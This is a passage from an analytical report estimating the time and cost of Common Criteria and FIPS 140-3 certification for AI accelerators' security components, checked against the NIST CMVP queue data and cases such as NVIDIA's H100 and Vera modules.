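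Some of the longer figures are also less independent than they look. *A Quantitative Analysis of Common Criteria Certification Practice* (Kaluvuri, Bezzi and Roudier) repeats the estimate of one to two years for EAL4 and adds that a new version of the product has often come out by then. The paper analysed the certificates of almost 1,900 products but took the durations from earlier work. atsec (2013) called slow evaluation a "perennial problem" and quoted the same complaint from a 2006 review. A Symantec director said in Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) that buyers often had to choose between an outdated evaluated product and a current unevaluated one. GAO's survey supports this, as 10 of 18 US agencies that had bought evaluated products said the products on NIAP's list were not the latest versions.

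The short times usually come from people who sell evaluations or advice, and who describe a project in which nothing goes wrong. The long times mostly date from when the US scheme still used EALs. The DRIVE OS evaluation is the best single guide for an AI chip company because its dates are recent and come from the project's own documents.

The time an evaluation takes also depends on what the "plus" in EAL4+ means. DRIVE OS earned it with a basic procedure for correcting flaws, which adds little work. Smart card makers often use it to show that a chip resists highly skilled attackers, which requires far more testing. An advertisement for "EAL4+ in four months" could refer to either.

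### Evaluation to a level or to a profile

In Europe, vendors commonly have a product evaluated to an EAL, with or without a protection profile. This is also the usual route for smart cards. Chips, smart cards and related devices account for 32.8% of the certificates in sec-certs' *Common Criteria*, more than any other category. Kaluvuri and colleagues found that these products had more profiles available than other categories, so smart-card makers can often combine a shared set of requirements with a high EAL. Only 14% of the certified products in their data conformed to any profile.

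An accelerator vendor could take the same route as NVIDIA did with DRIVE OS, without waiting for a profile, but the drawback is limited recognition abroad. Brown explains that under the international arrangement, other countries recognise a certificate only up to EAL2, plus flaw correction, unless the evaluation follows a "collaborative" profile developed by an international technical community. A separate European agreement covers higher levels. The European Union has also been replacing its members' national schemes with a common one, the EUCC, which took effect in February 2025 according to CCLab. DRIVE OS went through the Dutch national scheme, so its 18 months are weak evidence of how quickly the EUCC works.

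NIAP, by contrast, accepts a product only if it conforms exactly to a NIAP-approved profile, which determines what the lab must test. The vendor can choose among nine approved labs but can't choose the EAL. NIAP handled 81 evaluations in the 2024 financial year, according to its director's presentation, *US NIAP Overview* (Rolf, 2025). Network devices made up 48% of them and application software 26%.

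Because profiles narrow the work, schemes that rely on them can limit how long an evaluation takes. According to Apple, NIAP lists a product as "in evaluation" only after a kickoff meeting where it formally accepts the product. Each evaluation has a termination date, by which the vendor must have fixed the known vulnerabilities or submitted a plan and timeline for patching them, according to atsec's *Crucial Updates to Vulnerability Mitigation*. The Canadian scheme, which also gives priority to profiles, expects completion within six months of the public listing. It can grant an extension, take the product off the list or end the evaluation if the delay becomes unacceptable. Six months is therefore a reasonable assumption for a NIAP evaluation too.

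The limit doesn't cover work done before the listing. In Canada, the lab must finish evaluating the security target before the listing, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security considers further preparation necessary, such as checking in advance where the product falls short. If preparing the documents takes the six months that GAO reported, a profile-based evaluation takes about a year in total. A vendor whose documents are ready could finish in little more than half that time.

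### When no profile fits an accelerator

Rolf counts 52 NIAP profiles. They cover products such as network devices, applications, operating systems, mobile devices and encrypted drives, but none of the categories in Rolf's presentation is for AI accelerators. The two closest profiles are for dedicated security components, which store and protect keys, and general-purpose computing platforms.

A rule that NIAP introduced in February 2025 makes it difficult to borrow one of these profiles. The profile must cover the product's core functionality, which NIAP defines as the main purpose for which the vendor markets it, according to atsec's *Understanding the Update to NIAP Policy Letter #12*. Vendors market accelerators for AI computing, so a profile for key storage would not cover a whole accelerator. A vendor might submit the root of trust as a separate product, as NVIDIA did with the Vera PSC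 under FIPS 140-3, but NIAP could object that nobody buys the root of trust separately.

Where no suitable profile exists, Canada accepts evaluations up to EAL2 and considers EAL3 and EAL4 case by case. The lab must still cover the product's main functions and any others the government considers essential to the product's security. A private customer or regulator could choose to accept a Canadian or European certificate of this kind, but it would not put the accelerator on NIAP's list, from which US agencies have to choose products for national security systems.

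Before accelerators could be added to that list, somebody would have to write a profile for them. In March 2025, Rolf presented a plan to add quantum-resistant cryptography to NIAP's existing profiles in stages, with some updates done before 2025 and others due in late 2025 or afterwards. Product testing would follow in the 2026 financial year. Updating the whole collection would therefore take more than a year, even though the algorithms were already standardised. The writers of a new profile also have to agree on the threats, the security functions and a test for each function. NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon design their chips differently, and each would have reason to favour requirements that its own design already meets.

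It is therefore reasonable to assume that a new accelerator profile would take two years, and optimistic to assume one. With another year for the evaluation, the first US certificate would take about three years, which is longer than the interval between two NVIDIA architectures. Later accelerators would not have to wait for a new profile, provided the requirements in the first were not too specific to one design.

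### Estimates for an accelerator's root of trust

The estimates in the table are for an EAL4 evaluation without a profile, from the start of work on the security target to the certificate. The last two columns assume that this work begins on the day the part first ships. They apply the sales test to a part that sells evenly for 24 months, and the coverage test to computing power that doubles every nine months.

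| Estimate | Time | Cost | Sales still to come | Minimum coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 months | $300,000 | 75% | 63% |
| Middle | 18 months | $750,000 | 25% | 25% |
| High | 30 months | $2.5 million | None | 10% |

The low estimate follows jtsec's plan and assumes that the vendor already has most of the documents, the lab is free to start, and hardly any rework is needed. The middle estimate is the time DRIVE OS took. A root of trust may contain less code than a hypervisor, but the lab would have to examine hardware and attack it physically, so the evaluation could take more or less time than that. The high estimate adds GAO's six months of preparation to Young's maximum of two years. A vendor new to Common Criteria could need that long, especially if it wants to show resistance to highly skilled attackers.

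The cost estimates are even rougher. The low and middle figures are the two ends of Young's range for EAL4, which is old and may not include the cost of the vendor's own staff. The high figure, $2.5 million, is the most that vendors reported spending on comparable evaluations in the 1990s. Even that is small for this industry, since NVIDIA earned as much from Rubin about every 16 minutes in the quarter that ended in October 2026.

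Money is therefore unlikely to stop a large vendor from certifying every new architecture, but time is a tighter constraint. On the middle estimate, a vendor that wants its certificate within nine months of the first shipment has to begin nine months before that shipment. On the high estimate, it has to begin 21 months before, when the final chip may not exist yet.

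## Estimating the time and cost of a FIPS 140-3 validation

A FIPS 140-3 lab usually has less to examine than a Common Criteria lab at EAL4, because it tests only the cryptographic module and works from fixed requirements. But submissions piled up at the CMVP, and in May 2024 the government stage alone took about two years. By the end of November 2026 the expected wait for that stage had fallen to about five months, but many published estimates still include the old wait.

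### From algorithm tests to the certificate

The table shows the steps a module goes through, in order. The last column gives the number of modules that NIST (2026) listed at each government step on 30 November 2026.

| Step | Who has to act | What can stall it | Modules displayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm testing | Vendor and lab | No direct access to the chip's cryptographic circuits | – |
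| Entropy validation | Lab, then NIST | Missing data, NIST's separate queue | – |
| Lab testing | Lab and vendor | Any requirement that the module fails | – |
| Fee payment | Lab and NIST's billing office | Late payment, absent billing staff | 3 |
| Pending resubmission | Lab | Faults that the CMVP finds in its first quick check | 13 |
| Pending review | CMVP | Too few reviewers | 13 |
| Review | CMVP | Complex modules, poor documents | 69 |
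| Comments with the lab | Lab and vendor | New tests, rewritten documents | 52 |
| Comments with the CMVP | CMVP | Answers that raise further comments | 19 |
| Finalization | CMVP and lab | Late corrections | 3 |

Algorithm testing shows whether the module encrypts, signs and hashes correctly. The tester runs inputs from a NIST server through the module and sends the outputs back for checking. In *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process*, a talk from the test lab Lightship Security, Lawlor (2025) advises vendors to practise early on NIST's free demonstration server. If a chip's normal firmware offers no way to send test data straight to the cryptographic circuits, the chip maker's engineers also have to build one.

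A module's entropy source produces the randomness for its keys. On a chip, this is usually a circuit that measures electrical noise. NIST validates the entropy source separately and issues a certificate for it. In September 2025, Geomys, which maintains the Go programming language's cryptographic module, warned its customers that NIST's entropy queue took up to three months and that the testing lab could not submit the module until the entropy certificate arrived. Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 December update* (2025) describes this certificate as effectively a requirement for any module submitted from 2026 onwards.

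Geomys' own entropy source took about three months to certify, from mid-December 2025 to mid-March 2026, when the company announced the certificate in its *Go and FIPS 140 March update* (2026). Its *Go and FIPS 140 February update* (2026) reports that all the algorithm and functional tests were finished by then. But NIST's comments suggested that it might want data the lab had never asked Geomys to collect, under procedures that did not appear to be public. A chip maker with everything else ready could lose months in the same way.

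Lawlor puts the lab's testing time at two to four months. That is probably optimistic for an accelerator, because hardware at level 2 and above also needs physical tests, and the vendor has to ship samples or host the testers. A module must meet every requirement that applies to it, so the vendor has to correct each failure, however small, and return the module or its documents to the lab. If the lab wants to depart from the prescribed tests, it needs the CMVP's approval before it submits the report. This could well come up with a root of trust spread over several processors.

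Payment is normally quick. In two cases from 2026, modules spent three days (sec-certs, *FIPS 140 MIP entry*) and 16 days (sec-certs) at this step. However, Lawlor reports that during the US government shutdown of October 2025, the CMVP's reviewers kept working but the administrative staff who handle fees did not.

The CMVP then checks the documents for common problems. If it sends them back to the lab, the module keeps its place in the queue, but some labs take a long time to reply. One module on the November list had been pending resubmission since 1 December 2025. Reviewers take new modules and substantially updated ones from a single queue, first come, first served. Once a review begins, the vendor has 24 months to complete the validation. If the vendor misses that deadline, the CMVP may drop the module and make the vendor start again.

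Labs also have deadlines for answering the CMVP's comments. Under NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025), the CMVP puts a module on hold if the lab has not answered within 90 days. It sends a warning after 150 days and drops the module after 180 unless the lab justifies the delay. The CMVP seems more lenient in practice. On 30 November, 52 modules were waiting for an answer from their lab. Of these, 12 had been waiting for more than 90 days and five for more than 180, but none of the displayed modules was marked as on hold.

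In all, the lab had to act next on 65 of the 172 displayed modules, and the CMVP on 101. Hiring more reviewers would therefore have no immediate effect on more than a third of the modules in the government stage.

### Fees and other costs

NIST's own charges are small. For a new module, NIST charges $16,000 at level 1, $17,000 at level 2, $17,500 at level 3 and $19,000 at level 4 (NIST, 2026). Validating a new entropy source costs another $5,500. An accelerator maker that wants level 2, as NVIDIA did for the H100, would pay NIST $22,500 for a new module and a new entropy source.

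NIST adds an extended fee if a review takes unusual effort. The fee is $4,000 for a level 2 module and $1,500 for an entropy source, and the two together would bring the total to $28,000. One reason NIST's manual gives for charging the fee is that a module represents a new technology or is unusually complex, so an accelerator vendor should budget for it.

Other grounds, such as incomplete documents or too many rounds of comments, are the lab's fault and also earn it penalty points. If a lab collects 12 points within two years, the CMVP recommends suspending its accreditation and may put all its pending work on hold during a suspension. A vendor with perfect documents could therefore be delayed by its lab's poor work for someone else.

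Labs set their own prices, and NIST's *Information on CST Lab Accreditation and Fees* (2016) refers vendors to each lab. The best available estimate is in *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs*, by the market-research firm ABI Research. It puts the combined cost of NIST's fees, the lab and consultants at $200,000 or more. Algorithm validation, including internal preparation, adds at least another $100,000. The estimate is for hardware security modules, dedicated devices for storing and using keys. A chip's root of trust does similar work, so $300,000 is a reasonable starting point. That equals the low end of Young's range for an EAL4 evaluation.

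### How the backlog grew and shrank

The CMVP began accepting FIPS 140-3 modules for review in 2022 but had validated only 19 by the first half of 2024, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue*. In figures Corsec reproduces from a monitoring project run on Amazon's cloud, the government wait for a FIPS 140-3 module rose from 620 days (about 20 months) in December 2023 to 728 days (about 24 months) in May 2024. The wait for modules under the older FIPS 140-2 stayed at about 13 months.

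On 21 February 2024 the CMVP announced a way to shorten the queue. Vendors that had submitted a module before 1 January 2024 could choose an interim certificate, which the CMVP would issue after a lighter review. The certificate would last two years instead of five. atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* (2024) describes the result as "reduced assurance", and Corsec warned that nobody could guarantee that federal agencies would accept these certificates. The CMVP planned to start processing requests on 3 June 2024 and set labs a final deadline of 1 December.

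The two labs disagree about how well this worked. In November 2024 atsec called the queue "much improved" and said that the CMVP would start 2025 with 24 reviews a month. Lawlor said in October 2025 that the interim certificates had not significantly shortened validation times. Lawlor's slides give 13 to 15 months in the queue, well below the two years of May 2024 but still longer than many accelerators are on sale before a refresh. The CMVP issued only seven validations in August and September 2025.

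By then the CMVP had lost staff. Lawlor estimated that it had about 15 people and called it a growing programme with shrinking resources, and atsec's *Updates on the ACMVP at ICMC 2026* mentions personnel changes at NIST in 2025. According to Lawlor, the CMVP told labs around 1 October 2025 that it would use "focused reviews" of some modules, such as level 1 software, to cut the queue to six months by the end of the year and eliminate it by mid-2026.

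The CMVP roughly met the first target for some vendors. According to sec-certs, Geomys's module waited 200 days for its review, until early December 2025, and an Amazon hardware module, which joined the queue four days after Geomys's, waited 329 days, until April 2026. Focused reviews of software may explain part of the difference, which would mean longer waits for chip makers, but two modules are too few to show it. The CMVP came close to the second target, but some months late. A second Geomys module, which entered the queue at the end of April 2026, still spent about 11 weeks there.

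The table gives the total number of modules in each stage. The September 2025 figures come from Lawlor. The July 2026 figures come from FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that authorises cloud services for federal use, and the November figures come from NIST. The August figures come from sec-certs' *FIPS 140 Modules In Process*, and the October figure comes from sec-certs' later copy of the same page.

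| Date | Government stage | At labs |
|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2025 | 236 | 243 |
| July 2026 | 285 | 234 |
| 3 August 2026 | 226 | – |
| 22 August 2026 | 196 | – |
| 19 October 2026 | 208 | – |
| 30 November 2026 | 181 | 226 (28 November) |

The total is a poor measure of the wait because it includes every module in the government stage, not just those waiting for a reviewer. It was higher in July 2026 than in September 2025, although modules had begun to move faster.

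### The queue at the end of November 2026

Of the 13 modules that NIST listed as pending review on 30 November, eight had been pending for less than a month and one for 33 days. The other four, all solid-state drives from SK hynix companies, had been pending since 2025. The CMVP has since reviewed many modules that arrived after them, so something particular to those drives probably caused the delay.

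Some of the eight modules may have waited longer than a month for a reviewer, because NIST gives the date on which a module entered its current status, not the date on which the lab submitted it. An Entrust module, for example, carried the date 24 November 2026, although sec-certs had recorded it in the government stage on 12 June. The date also changes if a module leaves the queue for corrections and comes back. The second Geomys module did this, and would have looked newly arrived in July after more than two months of waiting.

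Certificate numbers provide a better estimate, if the CMVP assigns them consecutively. It issued number 5247 in late April 2026, judging by the five-year expiry date on NIST's *Certificate #5247*, number 5446 on 28 July and number 5600 on 23 November. That is about 65 certificates a month from April to July and 40 a month from July to November. At 40 a month, the CMVP would need about four and a half months to finish all 181 modules in the government stage, so a module that joined at the end and kept its place would take about that long.

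The estimate is rough. Some certificates need little work, such as those for "rebrands", in which a company puts its own name on another company's validated module. A complicated new chip would take longer than the average. But some of the 181 modules are waiting for slow labs and don't hold up the ones behind them.

The recorded histories show similar times. The Amazon module took 48 days from the start of its review to finalization. According to sec-certs, an Intel networking module took 91. Geomys's first module took about 144 days from the start of its review to its certificate. With a month in the queue beforehand, the total is between two and a half and six months.

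The list of modules at labs is much less informative. NIST (2026) describes it as a marketing service for vendors and says the CMVP does not know when a lab will submit its report. According to the manual, NIST removes entries after 18 months, yet more than a quarter of those on the November list were older than that, and some dated from March 2024. A few products, such as IBM's FlashCore Module 4, appear on both lists, so the 226 entries may include modules that the labs have already submitted.

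Both lists are voluntary. Neither showed an NVIDIA module at the end of November, but NVIDIA may still have had modules in progress. They could be among the nine in the government stage whose names NIST withheld, or NVIDIA and its lab may have chosen not to list them at all.

### Why some estimates from 2026 are too long

ABI Research says that FIPS 140-3 certification takes 18 to 30 months and that modules wait close to two years before the CMVP starts its review. The Linux company CIQ says in its *FIPS Certification Status* that NIST's review typically takes at least 12 months.

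These figures were reasonable for modules that entered the government stage in 2024 or early 2025. Geomys's first module spent more than 11 months in that stage, even though it was level 1 software and reached the front of the queue sooner than others. A vendor that received its certificate in the first half of 2026 could have spent 18 months or more on the whole project. A module submitted in December 2026 no longer faces a two-year queue.

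The interim certificates and focused reviews did not speed up the vendor's and the lab's own work, such as preparing documents, building test tools, validating an entropy source or correcting a fault in the module. A vendor that takes a year over this work still needs about 17 months in total, so the old range can still apply to a badly prepared project.

### Whether the shorter wait can last

The CMVP has had backlogs before. In 2013 its queue grew from seven and a half months to ten in five months of work, according to SafeLogic's *The Post-Shutdown FIPS Validation Queue*. That year's government shutdown then stopped validations. NIST (2026) acknowledged in April that the program had historically struggled to keep up with the number of modules, and it is working to automate parts of the process.

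The CMVP issued about 154 certificates between late July and late November 2026, while the list shrank by about 45 modules. If few vendors withdrew, labs submitted around 110 modules in those four months, or 28 a month, about 12 a month fewer than the CMVP finished. If the CMVP finished only the 24 a month that it planned for early 2025, the list would start growing again.

The margin depends on a small staff. If the CMVP still has about 15 people, a few departures would matter. The margin probably also depends on the lighter reviews. So far these have not shortened the certificates' validity period as the interim procedure did, since Geomys's level 1 certificate of April 2026 is valid for the full five years. But if buyers found serious flaws in modules that had passed a focused review, the CMVP would be under pressure to return to full reviews, which would reduce its output.

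FIPS 140-2 ended on 21 September 2026. The CMVP had refused new modules under the old standard for more than four years, and Gervis (2025), in *What Happens on September 21, 2026*, warned vendors about the cut-off a year ahead. The peak of 285 modules in July 2026 fits a one-time rush to meet that date, so submissions may now fall. However, the number of modules at labs fell only from 234 in July to 226 in November, so there is no sign yet of a large drop in submissions.

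Vendors with interim certificates will add to the work because, according to Corsec, they can extend these two-year certificates to five years only by submitting an updated report. The first certificates began to expire in mid-2026, and the last will expire around the end of 2026 or in 2027.

Post-quantum cryptography could bring far more submissions. Vendors are replacing algorithms that a large quantum computer could break, and a module with the new algorithms needs a new or updated validation. SafeLogic submitted such a module on 19 May 2026 (Archer, 2026, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*). Six months later it was still in comment rounds. Only a few modules on NIST's lists have post-quantum cryptography in their names, but others also include it.

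If this demand doubled submissions to 56 a month while the CMVP's output stayed at 40, the list would grow by 16 modules a month and reach about 370 after a year. A new module would then wait more than nine months for its certificate. A vendor planning for Rubin Ultra in 2027 can reasonably assume that the government stage will take about six months. For Feynman in 2028, it would be safer to plan for a year.

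### Estimates for an accelerator's root of trust

The estimates in the table cover the period from the start of lab work to the issuing of the certificate. The last two columns use the same assumptions as the Common Criteria estimates.

| Estimate | Lab stage | Government stage | Total | Sales still to come | Minimum coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 months | 4 months | 7 months | 71% | 58% |
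| Middle | 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 50% | 40% |
| High | 6 months | 24 months | 30 months | None | 10% |

The low estimate assumes that the vendor has its documents and test tools ready, that the lab tests the module while NIST validates the entropy source, and that the CMVP has few comments. The middle estimate doubles the lab stage to allow for physical tests and a round of corrections. The doubling is a guess, because Lawlor's two to four months cover only the testing. The high estimate, which is not a forecast, combines the same lab stage with the queue the CMVP had in May 2024, only two and a half years ago.

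On the middle estimate, a vendor has to start lab work three months before the first shipment to get its certificate within nine months after it. This looks feasible for NVIDIA, which said seven months before the first racks shipped that Rubin was in full production. On the high estimate, the vendor would have to start 21 months before shipment, as on the high estimate for Common Criteria.

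## Checking the estimates against real products

The middle estimate for a FIPS 140-3 validation was 12 months, split evenly between the lab and the government stage. NVIDIA's H100 took 29 months, about three-quarters of it before NIST received the file. The sec-certs database has dated copies of NIST's lists of modules in the lab and government stages, which show when a module moved from one stage to the other, usually to within a few weeks.

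### Where the H100's 45 months went

The H100's entry on the lab list was dated 22 February 2024. According to sec-certs, it was still there on 20 August 2025, when it was the oldest of 230 entries, but by 14 October its date had changed to 25 August 2025. NIST gave no reason. The lab probably just renewed the listing, because entries expire after 18 months, and the old one reached that limit on Friday, 22 August, the last working day before the new date. It might also have restarted the testing. Anyone who saw only the new date would conclude that the lab finished in three to five months.

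The H100 module was still at the lab on 4 December 2025, according to sec-certs' copy for that day. By 25 January 2026 it was waiting for a government reviewer, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026), so the lab submitted its report in those seven weeks. The module was still listed by sec-certs as "Pending Review" on 5 June and was apparently in review on 24 July. According to sec-certs, the CMVP was dealing with the last comments on 25 July, and the certificate followed on 28 July. The numbering in atsec's *FIPS 140-2 and FIPS 140-3 Certificates* supports that date, since number 5445 also dates from 28 July and number 5461 from 5 August.

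Corsec's announcement gives the certificate number and the security level but no hardware or firmware versions. An operator has to look these up in the module's security policy on NIST's site and compare them with the cards in its racks.

The lag of 45 months therefore has three parts:

- **Before the lab listing:** 16 months, from the first volume shipments in October 2022 to February 2024.
- **Lab stage:** 21 to 23 months.
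- **Government stage:** six to eight months.

Between 83% and 87% of the lag arose before NIST received the file. The most likely explanation for the first 16 months is that NVIDIA started late, although it may have worked on documents before the listing. The long lab stage is harder to explain. The lab may have found faults, NVIDIA may have changed the firmware during testing, or neither may have been in a hurry.

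The H100's government stage was short partly because the lab submitted its report so late. If the lab had finished in six months, the H100 would have joined the government queue in August 2024, when it was close to its longest. With the two-year wait of May 2024, the certificate would have arrived in August 2026, a month later than it did. With the 13 to 15 months in Lawlor's slides, plus two or three months for the review, it would have arrived between November 2025 and February 2026. Saving 15 months or more at the lab would therefore have brought the certificate forward by eight months at most, because the H100 would have spent longer in the queue.

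An earlier start would have helped more, but with a 29-month process, NVIDIA would have had to deliver the module to the lab by February 2021 to get a certificate within nine months of first shipment. That was more than a year before it announced the H100.

### NVIDIA's Vera module took three months

NVIDIA's next known attempt went much faster. The Vera PSC, the security engine of the Vera processor, entered the government stage on 21 August 2026, the same month the first Rubin racks shipped. Payment took four days and waiting for a reviewer took another 22, according to sec-certs. The review began on 16 September and ended with certificate 5600 on 23 November. The government stage lasted 94 days, and the lag between first shipment and certification was about three months.

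If Vera sells evenly over 24 months, 88% of its sales will come after certification. If every part were certified as soon after release, and installed computing power doubled every nine months, at least 79% of it would be certified at all times.

However, Vera is the CPU that sits beside the Rubin GPUs. The certificate does not name the GPUs, which do most of the AI computation. It shows that NVIDIA can get a security block certified while the platform around it is still new, but not that NVIDIA could do the same for a whole GPU.

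The government queue explains little of the difference between the two cases. Vera's government stage was only three to five months shorter than the H100's, while its lag was 42 months shorter. Most of the gain must have come from an earlier start, a quicker lab stage, or both. The length of Vera's lab stage is unknown, because the module does not appear by name on the lab lists of August, October or December 2025. If testing took at least the two to four months that Lawlor gives, it must have started no later than April to June 2026, before the first racks shipped. Vera's module is also a single security engine, whereas the H100's certificate names the whole GPU.

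### Accelerators that do not appear

The lab lists for three dates in 2025 and the government lists for January, February, June and July 2026 have no entries named after Blackwell, the Rubin GPU, AMD's Instinct, Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium. The lab list of 28 November 2026, NIST's *IUT List* (2026), has none either, and NIST withheld only one of the 226 names on that list. Blackwell had been shipping for about two years by then.

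A module can join and leave the list between two copies and so appear in neither. Vera did this, entering the government stage after the July list and receiving its certificate a week before the end of November. A Blackwell module could have done the same, or it could be one of the entries whose names NIST withheld. The absence of accelerators from the lists is good evidence that few are in the process, but it doesn't prove that there are none.

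Some products on the lists are easy to mistake for accelerators. Google has a certificate for a storage encryption engine in the fifth generation of "Google Tensor", but Tensor is a phone processor, not a TPU. AMD has had a module for its Versal ACAP chips at a lab since 19 August 2025, but those are reprogrammable chips, a different product line from its Instinct accelerators. AMD's certificates in atsec's list are for the security coprocessors in its CPUs.

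Those coprocessors are still a useful comparison, since they do much the same work as an accelerator's root of trust. AMD launched its Genoa server processors in November 2022 and received the coprocessor's certificate 26 months later. It launched the next generation, Turin, in October 2024 and received that coprocessor's certificate 12 months later. Both certificates are for level 1, which requires less physical testing than the H100's level 2.

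Amazon certifies the hardware around its accelerators. Its Nitro cards handle networking, storage and security in its cloud servers, and three Nitro modules appear on the lists. A cloud company that encrypts customers' data on such a card may see less reason to certify the accelerator too. Encrypting on the card would protect data on its way to the accelerator, but it would not help a regulator who wanted the accelerator itself to check a licence.

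### Apple's yearly releases

Apple is a better test of a yearly schedule because it releases new operating systems every autumn and has their cryptographic modules revalidated. One of these modules, the secure key store, is hardware in Apple's own chips. It reaches level 2 overall and, in most versions, level 3 for physical security, which makes it a closer match for a root of trust than Apple's software modules.

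Apple's modules reach the lab on a regular schedule. The key store for OS 26, the 2025 release, appeared on the lab list on 17 October 2025, and two key-store modules for OS 27 appeared on 16 October 2026. The certificates have been far less regular. Between 22 May and 3 June 2026, Apple received six key-store certificates, two each for versions 13, 14 and 18.3, which had come out over more than two years.

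The version numbers appear to match Apple's operating systems. Versions 11.1 to 14 would be the macOS releases of late 2020 to 2023, and 18.3 would be the iOS release of January 2025. If so, the key store's lag was about 44 months for versions 11.1 and 12, 43 months for version 13, 32 months for version 14, and 16 months for version 18.3. Apple is an experienced applicant and its modules change gradually, but its lag for the first three of these versions was only a month or two shorter than the H100's.

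Even a 16-month lag is too long for a yearly release. OS 26 came out in September 2025, nearly nine months before the version 18.3 key store was certified. The OS 26 key store was probably also replaced before it was certified, since it was not on the government list by name on 25 July 2026, about two months before Apple's usual date for the next release. Apple therefore almost always has a certificate for some version of its key store, but rarely for the current one.

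Hardware has also tended to be certified later than software. Apple's hardware key store was certified 20 months after the software modules for version 11.1, and eight to ten months after those for version 13. The gap fell to about two months or less for version 14, and the version 18.3 key store was certified a month before one of the software modules. An estimate based on software alone would have been much too short for the older versions.

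Google's phone chips come closer to keeping pace. Phones with the fifth-generation Tensor went on sale in August 2025, and the chip's storage encryption engine received its certificate about nine months later, on 22 May 2026. Two weeks later, the sixth-generation engine was already on the government list. The engine does one narrow job and is certified at level 1, so it is easier to certify than a root of trust. Still, Google's example shows that a company releasing a new chip every year can get one block of it validated within a year of the chip going on sale.

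### All cases compared

The table lists the cases roughly in the order they reached the government. Stages and lags are in months. A dash means the lists give no date or the step had not happened. The starting dates for Apple's versions 13 and 14 are inferred from their absence from the August 2025 lab list.

| Module | Lab listing | Government stage began | Certificate | Lab stage | Government stage | Lag |
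|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD coprocessor, Genoa | – | – | 15 January 2025 | – | – | 26 |
| AMD coprocessor, Turin | – | – | 22 October 2025 | – | – | 12 |
| AWS Nitro security engine | – | 24 May 2025 | June 2026 | – | 12 | – |
| Intel network module | – | 7 June 2025 | May 2026 | – | 11 | – |
| Apple key store, version 13 | – | Before 20 August 2025 | 22 May and 3 June 2026 | – | Over 9 | 43 |
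| Apple key store, version 14 | – | Before 20 August 2025 | 3 June 2026 | – | Over 9 | 32 |
| Apple key store, version 18.3 | 17 December 2024 | August–October 2025 | 3 June 2026 | 8–10 | 8–9 | 16 |
| Google Tensor storage engine, fifth generation | – | Before 25 January 2026 | 22 May 2026 | – | Over 3 | 9 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 22 February 2024 | December 2025–January 2026 | 28 July 2026 | 21–23 | 6–8 | 45 |
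| Apple software modules, OS 26 | 17 October 2025 | June–July 2026 | – | 8–9 | – | – |
| NVIDIA Vera PSC | – | 21 August 2026 | 23 November 2026 | – | 3 | 3 |
| AMD Versal ACAP | 19 August 2025 | – | – | Over 15 | – | – |
| AWS Nitro networking module | 17 September 2025 | – | – | Over 14 | – | – |
| Apple key stores, OS 27 | 16 October 2026 | – | – | Over 1 | – | – |

The certificate dates for the AWS Nitro security engine and the Intel network module are the months when each product reached the final step and left the list.

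The later a module entered the government stage, the less time it spent there. The AWS engine took 377 days, the Intel module 341, Apple's version 18.3 key store between 232 and 287, the H100 between 184 and 236, and Vera 94. Nearly all of the improvement came from the wait for a reviewer:

- **AWS Nitro security engine:** 329 days of waiting, then 48 days from the start of the review to the final step (sec-certs).
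- **Intel network module:** 250 days of waiting, then 91 days, of which the lab spent 40 answering comments (sec-certs).
- **H100:** at least 131 days of waiting, then at most 53 days to the certificate.
- **Vera PSC:** 26 days of payment and waiting, then 68 days to the certificate.

Once a reviewer opened the file, review of each of these modules took at most seven to 13 weeks, whether the module joined the queue in 2025 or 2026. Two to three months is therefore a reasonable minimum for the government stage, even with no queue.

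Modules also don't always leave the queue in the order they joined, despite its first-come, first-served rule. According to sec-certs, the AWS, Intel and NVIDIA modules were all waiting on 9 February 2026. The Intel module went into review three days later, but the AWS module, which had joined the queue two weeks before Intel's, waited until 18 April. A vendor therefore can't use its place in the queue to predict the month it will get its certificate.

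### What the cases change in the estimates

The H100 took 29 months to go from lab listing to certificate, close to the high estimate of 30 months. However, that estimate was based on a slow government stage, whereas the H100 spent about 22 of its 29 months at the lab.

Six months now looks too short as a middle estimate for the lab stage. Apple's version 18.3 key store took eight to ten months, and the Versal and Nitro networking modules had spent more than a year at their labs without reaching the government.

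These could be unusually slow cases, so a whole group of modules is a fairer check. The lab list of 20 August 2025 shows 27 modules that had joined in July 2025. On 4 December, four to five months after joining, 23 were still listed. By 28 November 2026, only two were. The typical lab stage therefore lasted more than four months and less than 16, and few modules finished testing within the two to four months that Lawlor gives. Some modules may have left the list because the vendor gave up, and the time listed can include periods when the lab was waiting for the vendor. A company in a hurry could finish faster than is typical.

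Nine months is a more realistic middle estimate for the lab stage of a hardware module. Six months still seems reasonable for the government stage, given the possible rise in submissions, so the total becomes 15 months instead of 12. If work starts on the day of the first shipment, a part that sells for 24 months has 38% of its sales left when the certificate arrives, and minimum coverage is 31%. To have the certificate within nine months of first shipment, the vendor has to deliver the module to the lab six months before shipment instead of three.

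The low estimate of seven months is still plausible. Nuvoton, which makes security chips, had version 3.3 of its cryptographic library on the lab list on 2 December 2025 and received a level 1 hardware certificate on 18 June 2026, six and a half months later. atsec's list includes a November 2025 certificate for version 3.0, so the lab probably had little new to examine. An accelerator maker's first validation is unlikely to be this fast.

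The Common Criteria estimates have no similar check, because DRIVE OS is the only NVIDIA product with a Common Criteria history documented in this report, and the middle estimate already comes from it.

### The H100 under the three tests

The H100 fails the sales test, because few if any sales were left when the certificate arrived.

The H100's certificate also does poorly on the coverage test. Hopper chips made up 77% of NVIDIA's installed computing power at the end of 2024. If the total then doubled every nine months, the capacity installed by the end of 2024 was only about 23% of the total by late July 2026, when the certificate arrived, and the Hopper part was about 18%. Counting Hopper chips sold after 2024 would raise that figure, but excluding the H200, which the certificate does not name, would lower it. A regulator who accepted only certified accelerators would probably have had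 less than a fifth of NVIDIA's computing power under certificate at that point, and the share has been shrinking since.

The remaining-life test gives a better result. The first H100s have 27 months left if they run for six years, but most H100s are newer. A card delivered in mid-2024 would run until mid-2030, with almost four years of certified service. The certificate is valid until July 2031, so few H100s will outlive it.

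### Who is missing from the lists

The cases above are a small and uneven sample. They include only modules whose vendors finished certification. If a vendor gives up, its module disappears from the lists without explanation, so the certified modules probably had fewer problems than the average applicant.

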